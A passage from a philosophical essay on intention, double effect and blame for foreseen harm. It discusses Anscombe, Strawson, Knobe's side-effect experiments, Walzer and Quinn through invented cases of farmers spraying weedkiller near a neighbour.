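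The letter is only partly an attack on double effect, though Law and Religion Forum presents it as one. That principle can permit harm as a side effect, but the man with the sword wounds his opponent as a means of saving his honour.

One can therefore accept the principle and still agree with Pascal about its abuse, as Anscombe (1961) did in *War and Murder*. She wrote that the denial of double effect had corrupted non-Catholic thought and that its abuse had corrupted Catholic thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes her example of a devout bomber who directs his intention so that any innocent blood he sheds is "accidental". Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect* quotes another of her examples, a man who offers money for a spiritual benefit and says that it is only an inducement, not a price. She thought such people misunderstood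 what an intention is.

### The man at the pump

Anscombe had already tried to correct that idea in *Intention* (1957). Wiseman's *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* connects the book with a quarrel at Oxford in 1956, when Anscombe opposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One of Truman's defenders said that a man was not responsible just because "his signature is at the foot of the order", which described what Truman did without mentioning the people killed.

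In Anscombe's example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will notice until it is too late. The leaders of a great state live in the house with their families. These leaders are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war. The poisoner hopes better men will replace them, and has explained all this to the man at the pump.

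If we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is working the pump. He is doing that to fill the cistern, and he is filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action, and the action is intentional under each of these descriptions. He is also clicking out a rhythm and earning some money, but in this version he isn't pumping to do either.

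Suppose instead that he answers, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". Anscombe accepts that if this is true, he is not poisoning anybody intentionally, because his aim is to earn his wages and the deaths are a side effect. But she denies that he can make it true by saying it, whether to other people or to himself.

Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reconstructs one of her reasons. If an intention were a separate thing that people could attach to whatever they were doing, any action could have any intention. A man chopping vegetables in his kitchen could be commuting to work. A man accused of murder could reply that he had decided his intention was merely to get paid.

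Another reason is that the words can occur without the intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) gives the example of someone who says to himself "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke. Anscombe also points out that making a speech to oneself is an action, and we can ask why someone does it. The man at the pump might do it to avoid thinking about whose side he is on. If so, the speech is a second action with its own intention, and his reason for pumping hasn't changed.

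We can test the man's claim that he is just doing his job against the rest of what he does. We can ask whether pumping is really his job, whether he is working his usual hours, and whether he would continue if the water were cleaned or if he were no longer paid. If he hears that the cistern is not yet poisonous enough and stays for two extra hours without pay, he is not just doing his job, whatever he tells himself.

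Even if his story is true, it is a poor defence. He knew what was in the water and could have stopped pumping, but he carried on for a day's wages. A man who hated the work but kept pumping would have given up no more than one who didn't care.

Millgram thinks that Anscombe's argument will not persuade philosophers such as Michael Bratman, who hold that an intention is a mental state. They can answer that a state capable of guiding a man's pumping must fit closely with everything else he is doing, so he can't adopt it at will. This is a reasonable defence of their theory, but it doesn't help the man at the pump, because on their view too, a sentence that runs through his head without guiding his arm is not his intention.

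### Authority over one's own aims

Anscombe's view may seem to give the man himself too little say in what he intends. Two men could work alternate shifts at the pump with the same hours, wages and knowledge, one for the money and the other in the hope of killing the people in the house. Somebody who watched them all week might not be able to tell which man had which aim, yet each could say straight away what he was trying to do.

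Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compared this to a man who directs a building project entirely by giving orders. If all goes well, he knows what his workers are building although he never sees the site. So when someone tells us what he is aiming at, we should normally believe him.

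But people cannot change their aim just by describing it differently, even if they know what it is. They can also be wrong about it, since, as Speaks notes, they sometimes deceive themselves about why they act. Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, discusses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a doctor who is about to give a dying patient an injection that will relieve his pain and also kill him. The doctor cannot work out whether she intends only to relieve the pain. Thomson thinks it absurd that the patient should go on suffering because his doctor is confused about herself. Cavanaugh replies that the doctor may give the injection, since she is sure that she intends to relieve the pain, does not know that she intends to kill, and is the only doctor available. Neither suggests that she could settle the question by telling herself that she only wants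 to relieve the pain.

The farmer's authority also depends on what he is claiming. If he says that he was not hoping for the illness, or that he felt sick as he started the engine, he is in a better position to know than anyone else. But when he says "I would have waited if it had only cost me £1,500", he is guessing how he would have behaved, and his wife, who has watched him deal with money for twenty years, might guess better.

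### Whether disapproval can make things worse

One could argue that the farmer's disapproval counts against him. If Ahmed hated the thought of his neighbour being ill, he can hardly say that he never thought of the danger. He saw the risk clearly, had a motive to wait, and sprayed anyway.

This is a good reason to treat Ahmed's disapproval as evidence that he knew about the risk. But we are assuming that all three farmers knew equally well what the risk was, so evidence of Ahmed's knowledge does not show that he is worse than Brown or Clark.

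Ahmed's disapproval might also show that he knew the spraying was wrong, but it need not, because hating a harm is different from believing that one ought not to cause it. A judge can hate sending a mother to prison and still be sure that the sentence is right. Ahmed may hate the risk and sincerely believe that £2,000 justifies it. If he did believe that the spraying was wrong, he can't offer the excuse that he sincerely thought it was permissible. Brown might try that excuse, though it would not be very convincing from someone who had never thought about his neighbour's health.

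It also seems perverse for caring to add to the blame, because Ahmed could then make himself less culpable by training himself not to care about his neighbour, even if he sprayed just as before.

Disapproval can add to the harm when other people rely on it. Suppose Ahmed has often told his neighbour that he hates spray drift and would never spray in a high wind. The neighbour believes him and leaves his windows open. If Ahmed then sprays in a high wind without warning, he exposes his neighbour to more drift than Brown would have, because the neighbour would not have trusted Brown and would have kept his windows shut.

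## Whether reluctance lessens blame

Sidgwick's argument is compatible with the weaker claim that disapproval can reduce blame without removing it. If disapproval does reduce blame, Ahmed, who hates the thought of his neighbour being ill, deserves less blame than Brown, who does not care, or Clark, who rather likes the idea. For all three, £2,000 is about a week's profit.

People often plead reluctance and pressure together, so we add a fourth farmer, Dunn. He hates the thought of the illness as much as Ahmed does, but he is behind with his mortgage and would lose his house if he lost £2,000. We assume the drift can permanently damage the neighbour's lungs, so even Dunn ought to wait. If keeping his house justified the risk, there would be no blame to reduce.

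### Blame as a response to ill will

Quality-of-will theories hold that people deserve blame for the disregard for others that their acts express. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture published in 1962, starts from how much we mind what other people's actions show about their attitude to us. Someone who treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt or malice, but you will not resent it in the same way.

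Strawson thinks resentment reflects a demand that other people show us some goodwill. An ordinary excuse leaves the demand in place and shows that the agent met it despite the injury. He may not have known what he was doing, or somebody may have pushed him. Strawson also excuses the agent who "had reluctantly to cause the injury for reasons which acceptably override his reluctance".

Ahmed can offer only half of that plea. He was reluctant, but a week's profit is not an acceptable reason for risking someone's lungs. Dunn comes closer, since people might well say the bank left him no alternative, but we have assumed that his reason was not quite good enough either. Strawson does not suggest that reluctance excuses anyone who lacks a good reason. But he speaks of degrees of resentment, so one could argue that Ahmed showed his neighbour a little more regard than Brown did and deserves a little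 less resentment.

Strawson is less helpful about Clark, because he mentions contemptuous disregard alongside a malevolent wish to injure without saying which is worse. It is also unclear whether Clark's malice shows in what he does, since he would have sprayed without it.

Nomy Arpaly, who defends a similar theory, distinguishes ill will from a mere lack of good will, so Clark and Brown would have different faults. She judges people by what moves them, whatever they think of their own conduct. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape although he believes that this is wrong. She gives him credit because he is responding to his friend as a human being. By the same reasoning, Ahmed deserves no credit for disapproving of what he is doing unless some concern for his neighbour lies behind his disapproval.

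Antill (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law*, quotes T. M. Scanlon as saying that what someone does intentionally shows how she weighs the effects she expects. She may see them as reasons for acting, as drawbacks to avoid if possible, as drawbacks to accept or as inconsequential. Clark sees the illness as a small bonus and Brown sees it as inconsequential. Ahmed sees it as a drawback, but one he will let his neighbour suffer for a week's profit. Dunn will do the same only to keep his house. If blame depends on these evaluations, Clark deserves the most and Dunn the least.

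### How much concern the farmers show

Antill turns this idea into rough arithmetic, using a formula from the law of accidents. Let B be what the agent gains by acting, P the probability of harm as he sees it, and L the weight he gives to the other person's loss. He would not have acted if P × L had been greater than B, so L can be at most B ÷ P.

Each farmer who sprays today adds 55 percentage points to his neighbour's risk of illness. Ahmed, Brown and Clark do it for £2,000, so none of them can have given the illness a weight of more than about £3,600. If Dunn's house is worth £50,000 to him, he could have given the illness a weight of up to about £91,000 and still sprayed. But if a decent person would give it a weight of £100,000, the extra risk would count for £55,000, which is more than the house is worth to Dunn, so he should still have waited.

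On these figures, Brown gives the illness no weight and falls short by the whole £100,000. Clark falls short by more, because he counts the illness as a benefit. Ahmed falls short by at least £96,400, while Dunn may fall short by only £9,000.

Nobody has such a list of prices in mind, and money is a crude measure of concern, but the exact figures don't matter much. Ahmed's reluctance makes him only slightly different from Brown, because a man who cared a great deal about his neighbour's lungs would not risk them for a week's profit. The pressure on Dunn makes a much bigger difference.

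However, the formula gives only an upper limit on how much Dunn cared, so the pressure he was under does not prove that he cared at all. A fifth farmer, Evans, would also lose his house by waiting but cares no more about his neighbour than Brown does. On a quality-of-will theory, Evans seems as bad as Brown. That is a little hard to accept, since Evans did exactly what Dunn did and had just as much to lose.

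Antill's main claim is that someone who intends a harm can be less culpable than someone who only risks it. One of his examples draws on research by criminologists Angela Browne and Kirk Williams on killings by women. More than half of the victims were intimate partners, and 75% to 93% of the women in those cases reported that the victim had abused them. Many women in this position seek help from the police, relatives or shelters before they kill. Antill compares them with Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who knelt on George Floyd's neck for nine and a half minutes. Chauvin said he was only trying to help arrest Floyd, but he had gentler ways to do so.

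If a nightclub owner locks a fire exit to gain £500 in entry fees, and thinks this has a 1% chance of killing somebody, he values that person's life at £50,000 at most (£500 divided by 1%). A woman who kills because she sees no other escape from years of violence may value her victim's life far more highly, even though she intends to kill him.

However, the women in Antill's examples were more reluctant than Chauvin but also had far more at stake. Those stakes make their killings compatible with concern for the victim's life, just as Dunn's mortgage makes his spraying compatible with concern for his neighbour, but they don't show that the women had that concern. Better evidence is that so many of them tried something else first.

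The usual opposing argument, which Antill quotes from Kimberly Ferzan, is that someone who acts on purpose aims at a wrong, while someone who acts knowingly only tolerates it. Antill replies that people who harm others as a means may also regard the harm as a cost. Whether the harm is a means or a side effect depends on circumstances that are a matter of luck. Antill's reply seems right, since a hired killer who dislikes the death also counts it as a cost.

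Defenders of the usual view can also say that people who aim at a harm will pursue it, as the farmer who covets the land would wait for the wind to change back. Antill answers that a different change would favour the reluctant agent. If a shop started selling a £50 nozzle that prevented drift, Ahmed would presumably buy one and Brown would not. Antill calls a readiness to seek and use such alternatives, even at some sacrifice, an avoidance commitment. Asking whether someone has this commitment is close to asking what they would have given up to avoid the harm, and requires the same sort of evidence.

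### Blame for the choice

The legal theorist Larry Alexander also writes about concern for others, but his theory treats reluctance differently. He proposed a single conception of criminal culpability in *Insufficient concern* (2000) and defended one at length, with Ferzan and Stephen Morse, in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). According to the book, a person is culpable for choosing to risk other people's legally protected interests, and how culpable he is depends on how great he believes the risk is and on his reasons for imposing it. As Antill quotes them, Alexander and Ferzan regard even harming someone on purpose as "just a special case of recklessness".

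Ahmed, Brown and Clark all believed that they were imposing the same risk, and they all imposed it for £2,000. If only the risk and the reasons matter, the three are equally culpable, as the strong claim requires, however much or little each cared about his neighbour. Clark would be worse if the prospect of his neighbour's illness were one of his reasons for spraying, but it was not. Dunn and Evans are less culpable than these three because they shared a better reason, even though Evans didn't care about his neighbour at all.

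The main argument for such a view is that people can control what they choose. Alec Walen explains in his review that, according to the book, normal adults control their choices in any circumstances but do not have the same control over the results. Sidgwick had similarly pointed out that feelings are only partly under a person's control.

Someone who thinks that blame depends on regard for others can reach much the same result. Sarch (2023), in *Too Objective for Culpability*, argues that a person's culpability for an action should match the insufficient regard that can be seen in the action, not all the insufficient regard that motivated it. By spraying to save £2,000, Ahmed, Brown and Clark each show that they give the illness a weight of no more than £3,600. We could not learn of Brown's complete indifference or Clark's pleasure from the spraying. If we apply Sarch's view in this way,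 all three are equally culpable for what they did.

The most serious difficulty for the choice view is that it ignores a real difference between people once avoiding the harm costs enough. Suppose that Ahmed would have waited if it had cost him up to £1,500, and that Brown would have sprayed to save £20. If waiting had cost £500, only Brown would have sprayed and been to blame. When waiting costs £2,000, both spray, and it is odd if the same difference in how much they care no longer affects how much each is to blame.

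A defender can reply that people are to blame for what they do, not for what they would have done at another price. A man who would kill for £20 but never gets the offer is not a murderer. This is a good answer about a man who has done nothing, but Brown did act, and the question is how badly he treated his neighbour when he did. It seems coherent to say that Brown treated him worse than Ahmed did, because Brown gave no thought to what the neighbour stood to lose.

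The quality-of-will theory has its own difficulty, because it lessens Ahmed's blame on the basis of a reluctance that did his neighbour no good. The neighbour faced the same 60% risk from Ahmed as he would have from Brown, and for the same £2,000. Ahmed could spray in a high wind every summer, hate doing it, and be blamed less each time. Brown may have grown up in a family where nobody cared about other people, and he cannot start caring simply by deciding to.

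Strawson could answer that the neighbour does mind whether the farmer next door cares about him. He would certainly choose to live beside Ahmed rather than Brown. But this may show only that Ahmed is a better neighbour in general, since he will wait when waiting is easy. It is less clear that the man with damaged lungs has any reason to blame Ahmed less for the one day he did not wait.

Neither objection seems decisive, but the weaker claim is easier to defend against both than the strong one. Even a small difference in blame between Ahmed and Brown would refute the strong claim, and the case in which waiting costs £500 makes it hard to believe that there is none. The difference may well be small, however. On the invented figures, Ahmed's shortfall in proper concern is at most 4% smaller than Brown's. Both theories are consistent with Ahmed being to blame and Dunn being less to blame.

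### The chairman and the environment

Philosophers who disagree about such cases often appeal to what people would ordinarily say. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this in many experiments, mostly by asking participants whether a side effect was intentional. How much blame someone deserves for it is a separate question, and answers to one may be a poor guide to the other.

The best-known experiment is in Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003). He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories, chosen at random. In both, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board about a new programme that will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company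 starts the programme, and the environment suffers or benefits as the vice-president predicted.

Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. The chairman had the same aim and the same attitude to the environment in both stories.

Knobe tried a military version on another 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, saying he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers and only wants to take the hill. In one story, the order moves them into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it moves them out of the line of fire and saves them. When the order endangered the soldiers, 77% said the lieutenant intentionally put them in the line of fire, but when it saved them, only 30% said he intentionally took them out of it.

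The military version is the weaker test of the two. Knobe asked whether the lieutenant intentionally put soldiers in the line of fire, not whether he intentionally got them killed. Putting them there is very nearly what he ordered, and somebody could say he did that intentionally while denying that he intended any deaths.

Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across the two experiments, the average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise might explain why people were much more likely to call the bad side effects intentional than the good ones.

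That suggestion may be right, but the correlation is not strong evidence for it. Knobe calculated it across people who had read different stories. Those who read about a harm tended to give high ratings and to say "intentional", while those who read about a benefit tended to do neither. The difference between the stories could therefore produce much of the correlation, even if, among people who read the same story, those who blamed the chairman more were no more likely to think he acted intentionally.

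The difference between blame and praise is not very surprising, because the chairman shows no concern for the environment in either story. If people blame and praise one another for the concern they show, they should blame him for the harm and give him little credit for the good. Strawson had observed long before that we feel no gratitude for a benefit that was only an incidental result of someone's plans. But we still need to explain why so many people chose the word "intentionally" for a harm that the chairman was not aiming at.

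*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people, replacing the yes-or-no question about intention with a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 5.34 when the chairman harmed the environment and 2.17 when he helped it, a difference of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's original experiment. Ratings averaged 6.03 for blame and 2.54 for praise. The difference in judgments of intention was statistically significant in about 95% of the separate samples. The result is unusually solid, since only about half of the 28 findings that the project tested held up.

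In all of these stories, though, the chairman or the lieutenant resembles Brown. He says outright that he does not care, so we can't learn from readers' answers, however many we collect, whether they would blame a reluctant chairman less.

### Desire and the word "intentionally"

*Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) comes closer to the farmer's plea. Its six studies tested whether thinking an event blameworthy distorts people's judgment of whether somebody caused it intentionally. In the first four, people's judgments of intention varied systematically with how much the agent desired the effect, for both moral and non-moral actions.

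If they are right, "I did not want it" affects how people describe what somebody did. We would then expect people to be more willing to say that Clark made his neighbour ill intentionally than that Ahmed did. But some other experiments have found that the attitude the agent expresses makes little difference to whether people call a harmful side effect intentional.

In the last two studies, Guglielmo and Malle let people choose among several descriptions of what the agent had done. People then rarely said that he had caused the bad side effect intentionally. They distinguished doing it intentionally from doing it knowingly, even when the action was immoral.

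A person who must answer yes or no to "Did the chairman intentionally harm the environment?" may feel that "no" lets him off too lightly, because it suggests that he did not know what would happen. Saying that Sidgwick's nihilist did not kill the passengers intentionally has the same problem, but saying "he killed the passengers knowingly" avoids it. If people prefer that kind of description when it is available, Knobe's finding that 82% answered "yes" is poor support for Sidgwick's broad definition of intention.

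*Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) offers another explanation of the chairman's case based on the wording of the question. Its four experiments largely supported the idea that people understand questions about intentional harming and intentional helping in fundamentally different ways, taking the question about helping more literally. If so, Knobe's 82% and 23% are partly answers to different questions, and the gap between them is weaker evidence than it seems of what people think an intention is.

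Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) found that default attitudes best explained people's judgments of intention. A default attitude is, roughly, the attitude we expect anybody to have unless we hear otherwise. Most people expect a chairman to be at least somewhat against harming the environment, so one who says he doesn't care seems unusually willing to harm it. They do not expect him to be against helping it, so the same remark makes him seem unenthusiastic. When Proft and her colleagues changed the default attitude in their last study, people's judgments changed as predicted.

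On this explanation, people take "I don't care" to mean more than an absence of desire. We introduced Brown as a man with no attitude to his neighbour's illness, but his neighbour may see this as much more than neutrality, since anybody with ordinary feelings would be against the illness.

People may also call a bad side effect intentional because they have not thought for long. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, gave 172 people, mostly young adults, eight stories with bad side effects or eight with good ones. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average rating for intention was 5.23 for the bad side effects and 2.82 for the good ones. People answered faster about the bad ones, averaging 3.6 seconds compared with 4.3 for the good ones.

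Among people who read about bad side effects, those who described themselves as more rational or open-minded thinkers rated the effects as less intentional, as did those who took longer to answer. This suggests that people call bad side effects intentional partly because of a quick reaction that they would correct with further thought.

However, the correlations were only moderate, about 0.3 to 0.4, and the study did not test whether making participants think harder changed their answers. Their scores on a set of logic puzzles did not predict their judgments either, which weakens the case for better reasoning as the explanation. The study also provides little evidence about blame. It describes its stories as cases of negligence, but an agent who foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway is closer to reckless. A careful reader might decide that the agent did not harm anybody intentionally and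 still blame him just as much.

### From what people say to who deserves blame

Intention clearly matters to blame in some cases. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* reports an experiment in which people judged an agent much more severely when he did something wrong intentionally (an average rating of 4.44) than when he did so unintentionally (1.49). The effect was nearly the same for judgments of blame as for judgments of wrongness. But Ahmed and Brown both spray the field deliberately, and neither aims to cause the illness, so this result doesn't show whether people would blame one of them more than the other.

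Knobe's ratings of blame are closer to what we need, but they may not measure blame for the harm alone. He asked how much blame the chairman deserved for what he did, and the chairman both approved the programme and told his vice-president that he didn't care at all about harming the environment. Some of the blame may be for the remark. A defender of the strong claim could therefore accept that a chairman who said he was sorry would get a lower rating, and explain that people blamed him less for callousness but just as much for the harm.

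A better test would use two chairmen who approve the same programme for the same profit, one of whom hates the thought of the damage. Participants would judge separately how much each is to blame for the damage and what sort of person he seems to be. The test would also need two more chairmen, one sorry and one indifferent, whose companies will go bankrupt without the programme, to match Dunn and Evans. Otherwise, participants might blame the sorry chairman less only because they assume he was under pressure.

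Even if people blamed the regretful chairman less for the damage, that might be because they assumed he had looked for a cleaner method and would use one if he could. We could test this by telling people that both chairmen had refused to buy the same filter at the same price. If the difference in blame then disappeared, people had been treating his regret as evidence of how he would behave. If it remained, they probably thought the regret itself made him less blameworthy.

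Whether they would be right is a further question. Knobe says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" about what is intentional, and the same goes for blame. Surveys do have some bearing on a theory like Strawson's, which is partly about what people demand of one another. If almost nobody resented Brown more than Ahmed, it would be hard to say that Ahmed had better met that demand. Surveys are weaker evidence against the view that blame should depend on the choice, since someone who holds it can say that people who blame Ahmed less are being sentimental.

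People's reactions also depend on factors that neither theory includes. In the second stage of the experiment on wrongness and blame, people judged an agent more severely when harm resulted than when it did not, though the outcome made less than a third as much difference as the agent's intention. Whether Ahmed's neighbour falls ill does not change what Ahmed chose or how much he cared. If people would still blame him more when the neighbour falls ill, either they are mistaken or both theories are incomplete, and surveying more people would not settle which.

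## When causing a foreseen harm is permissible

Given the figures in our examples, Ahmed, Brown, Clark and even Dunn should have waited. A farmer whose spraying was permissible would not need an excuse, however ill his neighbour became. The principle of double effect is the best-known attempt to say when people may knowingly cause harm. It seems to suit cases like Ahmed's because it treats harm that a person aims at differently from harm that he only foresees.

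### From self-defence to four conditions

The principle goes back to Aquinas, in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*. A man who fights off an attacker can save his own life and also kill the attacker. Aquinas says that the moral character of an act depends on what the agent intends, and this man intends to save himself. Even so, he acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than he needs. Aquinas forbids a private person to intend to kill, even in self-defence, but allows a soldier to do so for the public good, though the soldier also sins if he acts from private animosity.

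In the next article, Aquinas says that a man who kills someone by chance while going about lawful business with due care is not guilty of the death. If he doesn't take care, he "does not escape being guilty of murder".

Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas had the modern principle in mind. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, discusses a 1937 dissertation by Vicente Alonso, who thought Aquinas used "intend" only for aiming at something as an ultimate end. On that reading, a defender may choose his attacker's death as a means of saving himself, provided he doesn't want it for its own sake. Mangan answers that Aquinas lets public officials intend a criminal's death for the common good, which is intending it as a means. This is a good argument about what Aquinas meant by "intend", but it leaves a puzzle about the defender, who may be able to stop the attacker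 only with a blow he expects to be fatal.

In Mangan's statement of the modern principle, a person may do something that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions all hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

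Mangan's example is Eleazar, in the First Book of Maccabees, who stabbed a war elephant from underneath because he thought the enemy king was riding it. He knew the elephant would fall on him. His death did nothing to bring down the king, so it was not a means to that end.

Modern writers usually compare two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that just as many civilians will die nearby. Under the principle, the terror bomber acts wrongly, while the tactical bomber may act permissibly if the factory is important enough.

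The other standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine. She may give it to relieve the pain, foreseeing that it will shorten the patient's life, but she may not give the same dose in order to kill. Alison McIntyre points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* that the medical assumption is false, since specialists broadly agree that opioids rarely depress breathing when doctors use them properly. The example still works as a thought experiment, but doctors who believe that proper pain relief shortens life may give too little of it.

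### Walzer's extra demand

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that these conditions are too lenient. He takes a case from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War. Richards's unit was clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. He and another man shouted down into one cellar twice and heard nothing, because the family inside was too frightened to answer. They were about to pull the pins when a young woman from the family came up the steps.

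Shouting was dangerous, because any German soldiers in the cellar could have come out firing. Walzer thinks the four conditions would have allowed Richards to throw his bombs without shouting first. Attacking enemy soldiers was legitimate, civilian deaths would not have served any purpose of his, and the military gain across many cellars would probably have been proportionate. Yet Walzer thinks Richards did only what we expect of a decent soldier when he shouted.

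Walzer therefore adds that the agent must try to reduce the foreseen harm as far as possible, "accepting costs to himself". Free French pilots did this when they bombed factories in occupied France from a very low altitude, which was more accurate but riskier for them. So did the Norwegian commandos who attacked a heavy-water plant at Vemork in 1943, after British and Norwegian officials had decided against bombing it. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. When the Germans resumed production behind stronger defences, American planes bombed the plant and killed twenty-two civilians. Walzer thinks double effect justified the bombing by then, but would not have justified it before anyone had tried a commando raid.

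To protect civilians, soldiers need not take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Civilians have a right to due care, much as people in a street do when a gas company works on the pipes. Proportion is a separate requirement. Soldiers must call off even the most careful attack if it would kill too many people for what it would achieve.

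Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, explains that Walzer asks for action as well as a good intention because a soldier could otherwise easily escape blame by closing his eyes, concentrating on the military target and doing what he was going to do anyway. Pascal's Jesuit defends duelling in the same way.

Luban also suggests comparing the risk that soldiers avoid with the risk that they transfer to civilians. He supposes that a shout would save any civilians in the cellar and that silence would leave them dead or injured. If there are Germans, a shout gives Richards a 50% chance of death or injury, and silence gives him none. If civilians and Germans are equally likely to be there, Richards would avoid a 25% risk to himself by keeping quiet, but would create a 50% risk of killing or injuring a family. Luban thinks it is wrong to transfer a large risk to others to escape a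 smaller one, because this treats one's own life as worth more than theirs.

If only one cellar in ten held a family and the rest held Germans, staying silent would spare Richards a 45% risk and create a 10% risk of harming a family. Luban's comparison would no longer clearly require him to shout, although the second risk falls on several people. Many just-war theorists would ask more of him. According to McMahan, the dominant view in that tradition is that soldiers must, up to a point, accept a greater risk than the one they would otherwise impose on civilians. Its defenders disagree about where that point lies.

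### The farmer under the four conditions

Killing weeds is innocent, and the neighbour's illness is only a side effect. So the farmers Ahmed, Brown and Clark all easily meet the first three conditions.

He fails because he has no proportionate reason. By our earlier figures for permanent lung damage, the extra risk far outweighs Ahmed's £2,000 and narrowly outweighs Dunn's house.

Suppose instead that the illness is only a week of coughing, which a decent person would weigh at £1,000. The extra 55 points of risk then count for £550, and £2,000 is a good enough reason to take that risk. But the farmer could leave a strip unsprayed along the boundary, which would cost him £100 and cut the risk by 30 points, worth £300. If he sprays right up to the boundary, he fails Walzer's demand. He also fails it if he doesn't telephone a warning, which would cost him almost nothing.

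Ahmed's disapproval gives him no advantage over Brown under the second condition, since Brown doesn't want the illness either. According to the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which McIntyre quotes, the agent may not "positively will" the bad effect. Somebody might argue that Clark does so because he rather likes it, but he sprays for the money and would not change his route to make the illness more likely. Ahmed's disapproval also doesn't make £2,000 a better reason to spray.

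McIntyre lists three common misreadings of the principle. The one closest to the farmer's plea is that a harm is permissible simply because the agent foresaw it without intending it. A doctor can't treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and justify it by saying that she only meant to stop the pain. McIntyre adds that calling civilian deaths a side effect doesn't show that the people who caused them bear no responsibility. Luban describes the principle as exonerating soldiers, but it can do so only where the attack was permissible, which requires a proportionate reason.

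People can also cause the harms they foresee, though some confuse foreseeing a harm with merely allowing it. The tactical bomber kills people by dropping bombs on them, and the farmer makes his neighbour ill by spraying.

The remaining misreading McIntyre identifies is that the principle condemns harming as a means because intending harm is wrong in itself. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life uses the loss of the leg as a means, and she may be very sorry about it. People can regret a harm they intend and be indifferent to one they don't, so the farmer's regret doesn't show whether the illness was a side effect.

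In *Christian Moral Principles*, the Catholic theologian Germain Grisez defends the distinction between what people choose and what they accept as a side effect. His example is someone who plays very loud music late at night, knowing it will disturb other people. This person proposes only to listen to music, and may even regret the disturbance. Grisez still holds him responsible for it, and thinks the others can rightly complain that he is selfish.

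Grisez holds that side effects are voluntary because the agent could avoid them by choosing differently. The music lover who keeps other people awake has nothing against their sleep. He is at fault because he lacks the commitment to them that would make him treat their interests on a par with his own. Grisez calls responsibility for side effects secondary, since people shape their characters mainly by what they choose, but he says it can be "just as grave". A drunk driver doesn't aim at a crash, yet the crash is his fault. So Grisez keeps the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, which Anscombe accused Sidgwick of abandoning, but he agrees with Sidgwick that not wanting the harm is no defence.

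### Means and very close side effects

The principle depends on telling a means from a side effect, which can be hard. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, discusses a surgeon who can save a woman in labour only by crushing the head of her unborn child. Some Catholic moralists condemn this operation but permit a surgeon to remove a cancerous womb, which also kills the child. They say the surgeon who crushes the head intends the child's death. But he only needs to change the shape of the head. If the child somehow survived, he would not think the operation had failed.

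Bennett then applies the same reasoning to the terror bomber, who needs people's bodies to be "inoperative" only long enough to convince the enemy that they are dead. If they all came back to life after the war, his plan would still have worked. It seems to follow that he doesn't intend their deaths, which is absurd. The farmer who covets his neighbour's land could similarly say that he only needs the neighbour to feel ill until the contract is signed, and that the lasting damage to the neighbour's lungs is a side effect.

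McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if we describe people's means this narrowly, the traditional principle becomes "limitlessly permissive". Bennett considers Philippa Foot's suggestion that a harm may be "too close" to the means for the agent to disown it, but objects that nobody has explained what closeness is or why it should matter. Anscombe had dismissed worries about borderline cases by saying that twilight does not stop us telling day from night. Her answer is fair for borderline cases, but the problem here also affects the terror bomber, who was supposed to be the clearest case of all.

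Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks whether the agent harms the victims by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves his purpose. The agent need not intend the harm itself. The terror bomber meets this description even if his purpose doesn't strictly require the civilians' deaths. The tactical bomber doesn't, because his plan would work just as well if no civilians lived near the factory. Quinn thinks that harming people as the terror bomber does is harder to justify because it presumes that they are available for one's purposes. A large enough benefit might still justify it.

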